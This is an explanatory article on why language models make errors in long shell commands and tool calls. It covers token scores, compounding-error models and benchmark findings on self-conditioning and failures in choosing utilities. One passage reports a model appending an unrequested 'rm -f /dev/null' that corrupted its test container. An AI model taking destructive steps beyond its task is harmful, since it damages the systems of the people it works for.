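# Why language models make errors in long structured commands, and how fixed command skeletons reduce them

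## What a structured command is and how a model writes one

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large amount of text to predict how a text continues. Most people use these models through chat, but models also write structured commands for other programs. A structured command is text that a program will parse (split into parts and work out the role of each) and act on. Examples include a line for a computer's shell (the program that reads and runs commands), a database query, and a request to a booking system.

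Structured commands matter more as people hand work to agents, which are models that software connects to tools and runs for many steps. NVIDIA's *Improving Bash Generation in Small Language Models with Grammar-Constrained Decoding* gives the example of Bash, the usual shell on Linux. One line of Bash can read files, change them or open network connections, so a mistake in that line can make the agent do the wrong thing. Many of these mistakes happen because a model writes text in small pieces, from left to right, and doesn't revise what it has already written.

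### Tokens, scores and choices

A language model reads and writes text in units called tokens. A token is often a word or part of one, and sometimes a punctuation mark or a space joined to the letters after it. Each model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens, usually tens or hundreds of thousands. Common English words tend to have their own token, but file paths and the names of obscure options mostly don't, so the model has to build them from several tokens.

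At every step the model computes a score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. NVIDIA published some real ones. Its researchers asked SmolLM2-360M-Instruct, an open model that is tiny by current standards, to read file names from a list and delete those files using the utilities `xargs` and `rm`. A right answer is `cat /workspace/files.txt | xargs rm`. With everything up to and including the vertical bar already in place, these were the five highest-scoring next tokens:

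| Next token | Logit | Probability relative to the top token |
|---|---|---|
| newline | 17.30 | 1 |
| space + `x` | 16.14 | 0.31 |
| space + `#` | 12.49 | 0.008 |
| `1` | 12.41 | 0.007 |
| `xt` | 12.32 | 0.007 |

The last column comes from the softmax function, which turns logits into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Calculating an exact probability requires every logit, but the ratio of two tokens' probabilities depends only on their own logits. The newline's logit is 1.16 higher than that of the space-plus-`x` token that begins `xargs`, and $e^{1.16}$ is about 3.2, so the newline is about 3.2 times as likely. The logits of the five listed tokens also show that the newline's probability is at most about 75%, and that of the space-plus-`x` token is at most about 23%.

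Something still has to pick a token. Greedy choice takes the highest score, which here is the newline, and the output breaks off with nothing after the bar. Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, so it would sometimes land on `xargs`. A setting called temperature controls how adventurous the draw is. The software divides every logit by the temperature before applying the softmax, so a temperature of 0.5 doubles the gap between the two leading tokens and stretches the ratio from 3.2 to about 10. Sampling is no cure, though. The randomness that occasionally rescues this command will occasionally spoil another one, where the top-scoring token was right. (Software can also strike out certain tokens before the choice, which is constrained decoding.)

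A much larger model would very likely score `xargs` first here. But it goes through the same steps.

Once the software has picked a token, it appends the token to the text and the model scores the whole vocabulary again. This is autoregressive generation: writing one token at a time, each chosen in the light of all the tokens before it. In symbols, if $x$ is the request and $y$ is an output of $T$ tokens, then

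$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$$

where $y_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $y_{<t}$ stands for all the output tokens before it. The last factor belongs to a special token that ends the output, because stopping is also something the model has to get right.

The equation is the chain rule of probability, which holds for any way of assigning probabilities to sequences. But generation commits to each token before computing the next factor, so it can miss the most probable command. Suppose (with invented numbers) that a model gives `tar` a probability of 0.6 as the first token and `zip` 0.4, and that the most probable completion has a probability of 0.5 after `tar` and 0.9 after `zip`. The best `zip` command is then more probable overall, at 0.36 against 0.30 for the best `tar` command. Greedy choice still produces the `tar` command because it compares only the probabilities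 of the next token.

The factors also vary widely in difficulty. Some tokens are nearly forced, such as the closing quotation mark after a finished pattern. Others are decision tokens, where the model must make a choice that the surrounding syntax does not determine.

### The parts of a command

Take an ordinary maintenance request: put every `.log` file under `/var/log/app` that has gone unmodified for at least eight days into a compressed archive at `/backup/app-logs.tar.gz`. One command that does this is

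```
find /var/log/app -type f -name '*.log' -mtime +7 -print0 | tar --null -czf /backup/app-logs.tar.gz -T -
```

It deletes no logs, although it does overwrite any earlier archive of the same name. Read from left to right, it has these parts:

| Part | Kind | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| `find` | utility | searches a directory tree |
| `/var/log/app` | value without a flag | sets where the search starts |
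| `-type f` | flag and value | keeps regular files, drops directories |
| `-name '*.log'` | flag and quoted value | keeps names ending in `.log` |
| `-mtime +7` | flag and value | keeps files last modified eight or more days ago |
| `-print0` | flag without a value | prints each name, then a null character |
| vertical bar | pipe | feeds the output of `find` into `tar` |
| `tar` | utility | packs files into one archive |
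| `--null` | flag without a value | expects null characters after names |
| `-czf /backup/app-logs.tar.gz` | three one-letter flags and a value | creates an archive, compresses it, writes it to this path |
| `-T -` | flag and value | takes the list of names from the pipe |
| newline | end of command | lets the shell run the line |

*Shell Command Language* (The Open Group, 2024), the part of the POSIX standard that defines the shell, uses "token" in a different sense, for the words and operators into which the shell splits a line. By that definition, the example has fifteen words and one operator, the pipe. A model splits text at different boundaries, so it usually needs several tokens for a path that the shell treats as a single word.

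Three of the parts are easy to get wrong, and the first is the number. The request mentions eight days, but the command has a 7 because `find` rounds a file's age down to whole 24-hour periods, according to the documentation from GNU, the free-software project behind these versions of `find` and `tar`. "More than seven" whole periods therefore means at least eight days. A model that copies the 8 from the request will leave out files between eight and nine days old.

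The command also needs the quotation marks around `*.log`. Without them, whether it works depends on the files in the current directory, because the shell replaces the pattern with any matching file names before `find` starts. If several names match, `find` stops with an error, which is common enough that GNU's manual page, *FIND(1)*, has an entry for it. If exactly one matches, `find` searches for only that name, without a warning. If none match, the usual shell settings pass the pattern through unchanged and the command works.

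Third, `-print0` and `--null` must be used together. A file name can contain a newline, so `-print0` makes `find` end each name with a null character, which no name can contain, and `--null` makes `tar` read the list the same way. Leaving out `--null` does little damage, because `tar` tries to detect such lists and prints a warning, according to GNU's *Reading Names from a File*. Using plain `-print` with `--null` makes `tar` read the whole list as one file name. The shell does not check that the flags on either side of the pipe match.

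### The same request as a tool call

A developer can also offer the model a ready-made function. A tool call is a model's request to run a named function with named arguments, usually written as JSON, a common text format for data. For the example it might look like this:

```
{
  "name": "archive_files",
  "arguments": {
    "root": "/var/log/app",
    "pattern": "*.log",
    "min_age_days": 8,
    "output": "/backup/app-logs.tar.gz"
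  }
}
```

OpenAI's *Function calling* describes a procedure in which the model only supplies a function's name and arguments, and the application runs its own code and sends the result back to the model. The developer describes the function beforehand with a schema, which specifies the fields, types and nesting that a structured output must have. A schema for `archive_files` would require three strings and one whole number, and allow no other fields.

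The pipe, the null characters and the odd seven are now all in the developer's code. Not every tool call works this way. Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude* lists Bash among the tools a model can call, and a call to Bash can contain the entire `find` line as a string inside the JSON. A schema that requires only a string will accept any string, including a broken command.

### Valid and correct

An output can pass three separate tests, and the example can fail each of them. The first is whether it parses. Leave out one quotation mark and it doesn't:

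```
find /var/log/app -type f -name '*.log -mtime +7 -print0 | tar --null -czf /backup/app-logs.tar.gz -T -
```

The shell now reads everything after the remaining quotation mark, including the pipe, as part of a quoted string that never ends, so it has no complete command to run. The shell checks commands against a grammar, a set of rules that defines which strings are well formed. The tool call is also malformed if its last brace is missing, which can happen when the output reaches a length limit.

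Next comes the schema. Writing `"min_age_days": "eight"` leaves the JSON well formed but puts a string where the schema wants a number. OpenAI's *Structured outputs* draws this line between two of the company's own features, an older one that ensures valid JSON and a newer one that also ensures a fit with the schema. Shell commands have no schema as such. Each utility checks its own flags, and only once it is running:

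```
find /var/log/app -type f -name '*.log' -mtme +7 -print0 | tar --null -czf /backup/app-logs.tar.gz -T -
```

The shell accepts this line, and `find` rejects the misspelt `-mtme`. But the shell has started `tar` as well, and `tar` receives an empty list. Normally it would refuse to create an empty archive. GNU's *tar Operations* explains that users kept destroying archives by typing `c` (create) where they meant `x` (extract), and the refusal guards against that. It does not apply when `-T` is present, as it is here, so `tar` writes an archive with nothing in it. By default the shell then takes the success or failure of a pipeline from its last command alone. An agent that checks only that status will conclude that the backup worked. (Switching on the shell's `pipefail` option would expose the failure.)

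The remaining test is whether the output does the task:

```
find /var/log/app -type f -name '*.log' -mtime -7 -print0 | tar --null -czf /backup/app-logs.tar.gz -T -
```

If the command has a minus sign instead of the plus, it archives the logs from the past week and leaves out the old ones. It produces no error because it is a valid command, even though it doesn't do what the user asked.

An output is valid if the parser or schema accepts it, and correct if it does what the user asked when it runs. A program can easily check validity, but correctness is harder to check, partly because a task usually has more than one right answer. *LLM-Supported Natural Language to Bash Translation* (Westenfelder, Hemberg and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of `du -s .` and `du -d 0 -h`, which both report the disk usage of the current directory but print it differently. Exact match counts an output as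 right only if every part of it matches the answer key, so it would mark one of these commands wrong if the key held the other.

The same researchers collected 300 pairs of commands that do the same job and 300 mismatched pairs, then tested automatic ways of telling the two kinds apart. BLEU, a score based on overlapping wording, recognised only 39% of the equivalent pairs. When the researchers ran both commands and had the June 2023 version of GPT-4, the strongest judge they tried, compare the results, it recognised 91% of the equivalent pairs and judged 95% of all 600 pairs correctly. A score based on comparing text can therefore badly understate how often a model's shell commands are right.

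### Why commands forgive less than prose

In prose, "bundle the old logs" and "pack up the old logs" work equally well, and a reader can still understand a sentence with a typo. A model that learned mostly from prose has learned from text in which small errors do little harm. In a command, replacing `find` with `search` fails on most systems because the shell looks for a program called `search` and there isn't one.

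Commands have synonyms, but only the ones their programmers built in. The GNU manual for `tar` lists 21 equivalent ways to write one short command that creates `archive.tar`, including `tar fc archive.tar`. It also lists similar-looking commands that mean something else, such as `tar -fc archive.tar`, where the added dash makes `tar` treat the `c` as the archive's name instead of an instruction to create an archive. For the same reason, changing `-czf` to `-cfz` in the running example makes `tar` write an uncompressed archive called `z` in the current directory.

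A one-character error can therefore stop a command, change its result or do no harm. Much of the running example would be the same for any similar request, including the pipe, the paired null flags and the order of the letters in `-czf`. A command skeleton is a command whose fixed parts are written in advance, with slots for the parts that vary. In the running example, the slots would hold the directory, the pattern, the age and the archive's path.

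## How small errors add up over a long output

Suppose the `find` and `tar` command from the previous section takes a model 50 tokens to write. If each token has a 99% chance of being right, the whole command has only about a 60% chance of being right. In 2023, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, used this arithmetic to argue against autoregressive generation in general, on a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". The arithmetic is right, but most of its assumptions don't hold for real models, which can make long outputs either more or less reliable than the formula predicts.

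### The simple argument

Let $e$ be the probability that a token is wrong. Assume that $e$ is the same for every token, that errors are independent of each other, and that there is no recovery, so one wrong token makes the whole output wrong. An output of $n$ tokens is then right only if all $n$ tokens are:

$$P(\text{right}) = (1-e)^n$$

With $e$ at 1% and $n$ at 100, this gives $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%. At 500 tokens it gives less than 1%.

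The formula also works in reverse. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, ask how long a task can get before the success rate drops to some level $s$. If each step succeeds with probability $p$, then $p^H = s$, and so

$$H = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

They call $H$ the horizon length. Some values:

| Accuracy per step | Length at 50% success | Length at 90% success |
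|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 69 | 10 |
| 0.999 | 693 | 105 |
| 0.9999 | 6,931 | 1,054 |

Cutting the error rate to a tenth makes the horizon ten times as long. Sinha and colleagues argue that short tests can understate progress, because an improvement from 99% to 99.9% accuracy looks trivial on a test of single steps. For commands, the 90% column is probably more useful, since few people would run an agent that gets half its commands wrong.

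*Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?* (November 2026) follows models through long terminal tasks divided into segments. On average, Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed a segment in 88% of the runs that reached it, and GLM-5.3-Flash did so in 74%. Over six segments, those rates compound to 47% and 16% of runs passing every segment. These results don't confirm LeCun's assumptions, though, because the averages are geometric means of conditional pass rates. Multiplying conditional rates gives the share of runs that pass everything whether or not the segments are independent.

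### Some tokens are riskier than others

The simple formula gives a closing quotation mark the same error rate as the choice between `-mtime +7` and `-mtime -7`. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, use two rates instead. Their "key" tokens are the ones that depend on distant context or general knowledge, while the rest follow from nearby text and syntax. (Key tokens are close to decision tokens, but the definition turns on distant context.) With $k$ key tokens out of $n$, the model is

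$$P(\text{right}) \approx (1-e_{\text{key}})^k\,(1-e_{\text{non}})^{n-k}$$

Having two error rates instead of one makes little difference by itself to the chance that the whole output is correct. In an invented example, 10 of 100 tokens are key and have an error rate of 5%, while the other 90 have an error rate of 0.01%. The whole output is correct about 59% of the time, compared with 60% if every token had the average error rate.

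The predicted success rate depends on how fast $k$, the number of key tokens, grows with the output. If the output grows to 1,000 tokens but contains only 20 key tokens, the two-rate model predicts about 33% success, while the single-rate model predicts 0.6%. If the key tokens grow in proportion, to 100, the two-rate model also predicts only about 0.5%.

Arbuzov and colleagues expect $k$ to grow slowly. If it grows like the logarithm of $n$, the chance of success falls as a power of $n$. If it grows like the square root, the chance of success follows a "stretched" exponential, which falls more gently than LeCun's. If $k$ levels off, reliability can stop depending on length, but only if $e_{\text{non}}$ also falls towards zero as the text gets longer. At a fixed 0.01%, errors in the ordinary tokens alone would reduce the chance of a correct 10,000-token output to 37%.

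The evidence that $k$ grows slowly is weak. The paper relies on a measurement that about 9% of tokens in natural text depend noticeably on distant context, but a constant 9% would make $k$ grow in proportion to $n$, so the decay would again be exponential, though at a lower rate. The paper also acknowledges that nobody has measured $k$ and the two error rates together on a single benchmark, so its curves are theoretical and not fitted to data.

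Commands may be hard for this model because each extra flag or path usually adds another choice. But if errors cluster at particular points, such as the first token of a Bash command, extra length elsewhere adds little risk of error.

In a follow-up paper, *The Architecture of Errors*, Arbuzov, Mosbacker and colleagues (2026) drop the assumption of independence. They divide key tokens into hard and easy ones and define each error rate as the chance that a decision goes wrong given that all the earlier ones were right. The product then follows from the chain rule. They argue that in the best-known examples of steep decay, the fall in accuracy depends more on the structure of the task, such as the number of facts to combine, than on the number of tokens. They concede that reliability remains a problem wherever the number of hard decisions grows with the task.

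### When one wrong token is final

Whether a wrong token ruins an output depends partly on the scoring method. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, counts an output as acceptable if its distance from a reference answer stays within some tolerance. Under exact match, no later text can make up for a single wrong token. If the distance measures meaning, a synonym does not increase it, and an error is unrecoverable only when the text so far rules out the intended meaning.

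For an output of $L$ tokens, Majumdar derives a lower bound on failure:

$$P(\text{failure}) \ge 1 - \gamma(L)\,e^{-\epsilon L}$$

Here $\epsilon$ is a lower bound on the chance, at each step, that the next token alone exceeds the tolerance. The factor $\gamma(L)$ is at most 1, and it shrinks when earlier errors have used up part of the tolerance. Setting $\gamma(L)$ to 1 gives nearly LeCun's formula, but as an upper limit on the chance of success.

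Majumdar then asks which positions in the output depend on each other, and measures this with conditional mutual information, which is how much knowing one token helps predict another once you know the request and the rest of the output. Any line of a poem may depend on any other, but in code the strongest links are mostly between neighbours, such as matching brackets, so the damage from an error should stay local.

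It seems plausible that code holds up better, but the bounds don't quite prove it. Majumdar shows that $\gamma(L) \ge e^{-c_1 L}$ for short-range links and $\gamma(L) \le 2e^{-c_2 L}$ for dense links. Both bounds are exponential in length, so comparing them requires values for the constants, which we don't have. The derivation also assumes that harm from earlier errors grows in proportion to these links, and that later tokens never undo an error.

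The assumption that later tokens can't correct an earlier error is close to true for a shell command. In prose, a writer can add "sorry, I meant eight days", but after a misspelt `-mtme`, the shell would just pass those words to `find` as more arguments. Distant parts of a command can also have to match, such as `-print0` before a pipe and `--null` after it.

Models recover from errors much more often in free text. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) examines the reasoning that models write before an answer. The researchers took questions that a model had answered correctly, replaced one reasoning step with a wrong one, deleted everything after it and let the model continue. The model corrected the error in 27% of cases and bypassed it in 45%, reaching the right answer either way. In the other 28%, the error led to a wrong answer. So a slip in the reasoning before a command may well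 do no harm, while the same slip inside the command usually will.

### Whether the error rate stays constant

Hou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models*, tested LeCun's formula directly within single outputs. Their tasks repeat one simple operation $N$ times, such as replacing every letter in a string with the next one in the alphabet, or adding two $N$-digit numbers. They tested models including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, all without tools, and counted an answer as correct only if every position was right.

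The formula failed on all 19 combinations of model and task. Accuracy stayed nearly perfect on short strings and then collapsed around a certain length, between 7 and 344 positions depending on the combination. The researchers describe the collapse with

$$P(\text{right}) = \exp\left(-\beta_0 N \alpha^{N-1}\right)$$

where $\beta_0$ is a basic error rate and $\alpha$ is how much it grows with each added position. If $\alpha$ is 1, the rate is constant. The fitted values ran from 1.003 to 1.10, which sounds harmless. But take $\beta_0 = 0.001$ and $\alpha = 1.03$ (invented values). Success is then 99% at 10 positions, 81% at 50 and 15% at 100, whereas a constant rate would still give 90% at 100. Three other curves fitted the data about as well, so the formula is only a description.

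Hou and colleagues take this to mean that earlier steps affect the error rate of later ones. A chain reaction of mistakes in the answer can't be the cause, however. Once one position is wrong, the answer has already failed, and further mistakes don't change the score. The models must have been more error-prone on longer strings even while everything they had written was still right. (Mistakes in hidden reasoning before the answer could play a part.)

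When Gemini 2.5 Pro multiplied strings of quantum operators in two parts instead of all at once, the length at which its accuracy fell to 50% rose from about 80 positions to 136. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper and weaker model, lost much of the benefit when it recombined the parts.

A constant error rate fits roughly when something disturbs every token equally. *Rationally Linearized MLPs* (2026) replaced some of a model's layers with approximations that need less compute but add a small error at each token. Compared with the original model, accuracy fell by 3% on outputs of about 1,500 tokens and by 41% at about 16,000. That implies two to four fatal errors per 100,000 tokens, although the longest outputs also came from harder maths problems.

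Different parts of the same task can have quite different error rates in an unmodified model. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) gave Qwen3-8B, a small open model, 400 records one at a time, with its reasoning switched off. The model had to flag repeated records, and for every other record it had to increase a counter and add two numbers.

Serval measured the hazard, the chance of an error at a given step if there has been none before. A falling success curve can't show whether the hazard is rising, because the curve falls even when the hazard is constant. The hazard for spotting repeats rose from about 2 in 1,000 before step 200 to 11 in 1,000 afterwards. The model made no counter errors in 8,000 steps. Repeats from 5 or 40 steps earlier were no harder to spot late in the task. The extra errors came from repeats much further back and from false alarms, which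 suggests that dependence on distant material matters more than position alone.

### Errors that lead to more errors

Long before chatbots, researchers worried that one error in a model's output could lead to more. In ordinary training, a model learns to predict each token of an existing text from the correct tokens before it. In use, it predicts from its own earlier tokens, including any mistakes, and training may not have prepared it for them. This mismatch is called exposure bias.

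Arbuzov and colleagues (2025) trace the formal version to work by Samy Bengio and colleagues in 2015. According to Sinha and colleagues, Marc'Aurelio Ranzato and colleagues proposed reinforcement learning as a remedy that same year. The model writes its own outputs and is rewarded for good ones, so it practises on its own prefixes. Adding artificial mistakes to the training text seems to be a poor substitute. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025), Wu, Kapur and colleagues trained models to fix such mistakes, but performance did not improve significantly even on simple tasks. Even when models detected an error, they often repeated it.

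Sinha and colleagues ran the best-known test of whether today's models still have this problem. They wanted to separate carrying out a long task from knowing how to do it, so they gave the model the knowledge, in a dictionary pairing common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99, and the plan, as one word per turn. The model only had to look up the word's number, add it to a running total and report the new total.

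The test used open models from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, and nearly all of them were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet within 15 turns, more than half the runs of the best model, Qwen3-32B, contained a mistake. At a constant 99% accuracy per turn, reaching that point would have taken 69 turns.

Accuracy on individual turns fell as the conversation grew. The cause could have been the length of the conversation or the mistakes in it. To find out, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with fabricated ones containing a chosen share of errors, and measured accuracy at turn 100. They checked only whether the model updated the previous total correctly, so starting from a wrong total didn't count as a new mistake.

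With an error-free history, accuracy was lower than on the first turn, so length alone reduces accuracy somewhat. Accuracy fell further as the share of errors in the history rose, an effect that Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. Three much larger models, Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B-Instruct, were nearly perfect at turn 100 after an error-free history but did worse when the history contained errors. This is possibly because models learn to write the most likely continuation, and after a long list of wrong sums, another wrong sum is fairly likely.

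The effect disappeared in the Qwen3 thinking models, which write out reasoning before they answer. They were just as accurate at turn 100 when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest two reasons. Reinforcement learning may have trained these models to produce correct answers rather than likely continuations. The software also removes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model works out each turn afresh. Merely prompting models to check their previous answers gave mixed results.

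Thinking also let models do far more in a single turn. When they had to answer immediately, even large non-thinking models could not add more than six numbers with 80% accuracy. With thinking, GPT-5 managed 2,176 and Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432.

It is less clear that thinking protects a model within one long answer. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) tested 55 models on tasks whose answers consist of many separately checkable items. When 15% of the earlier items in an answer were wrong, the next item was right only about half the time. This alone doesn't prove that earlier errors cause later ones, because a hard problem produces errors throughout. The paper also scores items by position, so one skipped item can make the following ones count as wrong.

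The researchers therefore ran an experiment on one task, in which the model replaced each letter of a DNA sequence with its partner (A with T, C with G). They edited the model's partial answer and had it write the next letter again. Adding errors lowered the chance of a correct letter by about 23 percentage points on average, and fixing errors raised it by about 12 points. Accuracy also declined with length even when they held the share of earlier errors fixed, but 95% of that decline came within the first 67 letters.

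Thinking models were much more accurate overall in this study, but their accuracy fell in a similar way after earlier errors. That comparison did not use edited answers, so it doesn't directly contradict Sinha and colleagues. The settings also differ, because a model can think again before every answer in the running-sum task, while a model writing one long answer has usually finished thinking before the first item.

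Tests published in 2026 extend the finding to tool calls and to somewhat stronger models. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) reports that six small models became more likely to write a particular tool call after that call had failed. With greedy decoding, they repeated the failed call token for token 19% of the time, compared with 0% before the failure. Most of the increase came from having the call in the transcript, and the error message made little difference.

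*Pigeonholing* (2026) covers larger models on spatial reasoning problems. With two wrong earlier answers in the context, GPT-4.1's accuracy on a problem was almost unrelated to its accuracy without them (rank correlation 0.13). The correlation was higher for Claude Sonnet 4.6 (0.52) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.73), so the wrong answers had less effect on which problems those models could solve. None of these self-conditioning experiments includes the strongest models of late 2026.

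### From many turns to one command

The same multiplication applies to a single long command, which succeeds only if all its decisions are right. But the figures don't carry over, because each turn of the running-sum task takes a lookup and an addition, whereas many tokens in a command are almost determined by the text before them. None of these experiments measured how success changes with the length of a shell command.

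Self-conditioning matters less inside a command than the many-turn results suggest. A command with `-mtme` instead of `-mtime` already fails, so a second mistake only makes it harder to repair. The effect matters more when an agent retries a command with its failed attempt still in the transcript.

A wrong value can also carry over from one turn to the next without any new mistake. When Serval added 10 to the counter in one of Qwen3-8B's earlier answers, the model kept counting from the wrong number in all 20 runs. Reminding the model of the true count before every message corrected its counting within two steps. A wrong directory in an agent's first command could presumably persist in the same way.

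Agents have chances to recover between turns. *When to Intervene?* (2026) looked at cases where an agent had recovered from one error and then made another. The agents recovered from 57% of these later errors, and from 76% when both errors were of the same type. A single command offers a comparable chance only before it runs, when the model can correct a draft in its reasoning or other software can check the finished text.

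Removing decisions should therefore prevent more errors than removing text. Suppose the `find` and `tar` command involves 12 decisions and the model gets each right 99% of the time, independently. The whole command is then right about 89% of the time. A skeleton that leaves only the directory, pattern, age and archive path to the model would raise that to about 96%, if each slot counts as one decision and is no harder than before. Cutting eight tokens that the preceding text almost fully determines would barely improve reliability.

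## Which parts of shell commands and tool calls go wrong

Westenfelder and colleagues studied which decisions cause failures in single lines of Bash. They gave eleven models one-sentence requests in English and ran the commands the models wrote.

Their test has 300 tasks, each with two different correct commands. They started from an older set of 224 tasks but found that 113 of those were duplicates or contained an error, such as an impossible request or a reference command that didn't work. On some of these tasks, a model could have given a correct command and still been marked wrong. Creating and checking the new test took over 100 hours.

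To score an answer, the researchers ran it and a correct command in identical containers (isolated Linux systems), then compared the changes to files and the printed output. For comparing the output they used a cheaper method than the GPT-4 judge from the same study. It recognised only 83% of equivalent commands, so the scores are probably somewhat low:

| Model | Score | Score after extracting the command |
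|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 12% | 32% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 17% | 49% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46% | 53% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 3B | 26% | 58% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 61% | 62% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 58% | 67% |
| GPT-4o mini | 71% | 72% |
| GPT-4o | 74% | 73% |

These results date from early 2025, and newer models seem to have no published scores on the same tasks. Most current tests give an agent a job that takes many commands, so their scores aren't comparable with these. One such test, *TerminalWorld* (2026), takes its tasks from recordings of people's terminal sessions. The best of the eight models tested, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, solved 62.5% of the tasks.

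Westenfelder and colleagues saw three kinds of failure. Some answers had the wrong format, with an explanation or formatting marks around the command. Some used a utility that couldn't do the job, and others weren't valid Bash.

The last column of the table suggests how common format errors were. Extracting the first code block from each answer more than doubled Qwen2.5-Coder 3B's score but did not improve GPT-4o's. A small model may therefore produce the right command and still fail because it adds a sentence of explanation. The runs with and without extraction used different prompts, though, so extraction may not explain the whole gain.

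Format errors can also appear when a model revises its work. *LLM-as-a-Judge for Reference-less Automatic Code Validation and Refinement* (2025) reports that most models marked their Bash code clearly on the first attempt. But after a round of self-correction, they often mixed the code with reasoning and examples, so the researchers had to extract it by hand.

### The first token

Westenfelder and colleagues studied wrong utilities more directly by measuring the probability that Llama 3.1 8B gave to each token in the correct commands. On average, the relative probability of the first token, which names the utility, was four orders of magnitude lower than that of the tokens after it. They concluded that the model is unlikely to pick the right utility, but that if it does, the right flags and arguments will probably follow.

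A factor of 10,000 probably exaggerates the problem. The same model solved 46% of the tasks with greedy decoding, so a suitable first token must often have had the highest score. A task can also have several good utilities, which have to share the probability. In *TerminalWorld*, the median overlap between agents' commands and those in the human recordings was only 21.4%. The model may also have given a high probability to formatting marks or an opening phrase, which would make every utility look unlikely. Later tokens don't have that competition, and in this measurement they always follow a correct beginning.

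Still, *NL2CMD* (Fu, Teng and colleagues, 2023), an older study of a much weaker model, also found most errors in the utility. The small model, trained only for this task, made over two thirds of its errors on 1,867 test commands in the utility and the rest in the flags. It most often confused `ls` and `grep` with `find`, perhaps because 63% of the commands in the original dataset began with `find`. But the test used placeholders for paths, numbers and patterns, so it could not count wrong values.

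If most errors occur at the first token, length alone can't explain why commands fail. Suppose (with invented numbers) that a model gets the first token, the utility name, right 60% of the time and each later token right 99.8% of the time. A 50-token command then succeeds about 54% of the time, and a 100-token command about 49%. If the same overall chance of error were spread evenly over the 50 tokens, doubling the length would cut success from 54% to 30%.

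A long pipeline is a different matter, because each pipe brings in another utility and so another risky choice. The model also has to decide when to stop. Westenfelder and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B to remove all empty folders from a directory, and it wrote:

```
find /system/temp -type d -empty -delete -print; rm -f /dev/null 2>&1
```

The part of the command before the semicolon completes the task. The rest deletes `/dev/null`, a special file that programs use to discard unwanted output, and this corrupted the test container. Many shell commands harmlessly end in `/dev/null 2>&1`, so the model may have continued with this familiar sequence of tokens when it should have stopped.

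Most unrequested steps do less damage. In *Execution-Based Evaluation of Natural Language to Bash and PowerShell for Incident Remediation* (2024), a model was asked for the date 90 days from today. Its command calculated the date correctly but stored it in a variable and printed nothing. The researchers thought this answer should pass and blamed their checker for failing it. That seems generous, because an agent that ran the command would get no output.

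### Longer commands and newer models

Few studies directly measure how accuracy changes with the number of flags, arguments or pipes. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (Shin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) comes closest, with pipelines of one to six commands. Its requests list the steps in order, for example taking the first five lines and then sorting them.

Researchers compared two ways for a model to produce its own training answers. The model either wrote the whole pipeline at once or wrote one command for each step, which software then joined with pipes. The joined answers were more accurate. The pipelines' length may not be the only reason for the difference, since the researchers had first trained the model on individual commands.

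For stronger models, there are figures on how often shell calls fail. Mak, Suresh and colleagues (2026), in *Is Bash All You Need?*, tested Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on two sets of simulated office tasks. Between 88% and 97% of the shell calls combined several elements, such as pipes, loops or multiple lines. The pooled results for both models were:

| Tasks | Tools available | Median lines per shell call | Shell calls that failed |
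|---|---|---|---|
| TheAgentCompany | shell | 2 | 7.9% |
| TheAgentCompany | shell and ready-made functions | 2 | 10.8% |
| APEX-Agents | shell | 12 | 4.4% |
| APEX-Agents | shell and ready-made functions | 16 | 9.3% |

When a shell was the only tool, the 12-line calls failed less often than the two-line calls. This isn't a clean test of length, because the tasks differ and the long calls mostly contained embedded programs instead of long chains of utilities. But the risk doesn't seem to rise by the same amount with every extra line.

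A failed call here is one that reports a failure, so commands that run without error but do the wrong thing are not counted. *Terminal Agents* (2026) shows that this definition can miss many failures. The researchers ran DeepSeek-V4-Flash on four terminal benchmarks and searched its records for signs of malformed commands, such as syntax errors, unknown commands and bad arguments. The rate rounded to 0.0% on each benchmark, yet the model solved only 24% to 59% of the tasks.

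The search rules were narrow, and between 7% and 14% of the model's commands ended with an error status. Some of these errors were probably harmless, since `grep` returns an error status whenever it finds no match. Even so, bad syntax can't be the main reason this model failed so many tasks.

Agents also tend to notice this kind of error and fix it. *ReTerm* (2026) divides agents' mistakes into five types and measures how often agents recover from each. The best-trained agent in the study recovered most often from mistaken commands and arguments. Its recovery rate for each of the other four types, including bad planning and inadequate checking, was 32% or lower. Similarly, *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 made about as many shell errors in the tasks it completed as in those it failed.

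The small models of early 2025 had trouble getting the format and the utility right. Newer models rarely seem to write commands the shell can't run, and when they do, the error message helps them. However, nobody seems to have repeated the first-token measurement on a strong model.

### Missing fields, wrong types and wrong values

In a tool call, the name of the function takes the place of the utility, but the model usually chooses it from a list. This seems to make the choice much easier. Bandlamudi, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Testing and Adapting REST APIs as LLM Tools*, turned 88 functions of three business services into tools and gave an agent requests to carry out with them. The agent chose from a small set of similar tools. These were the shares of 629 requests in which each error occurred (one request could produce several):

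| Error | Mistral-Large | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong tool | 3% | 1% |
| Missing argument | 9% | 19% |
| Invented argument name | 1% | 8% |
| Wrong type | 20% | 45% |
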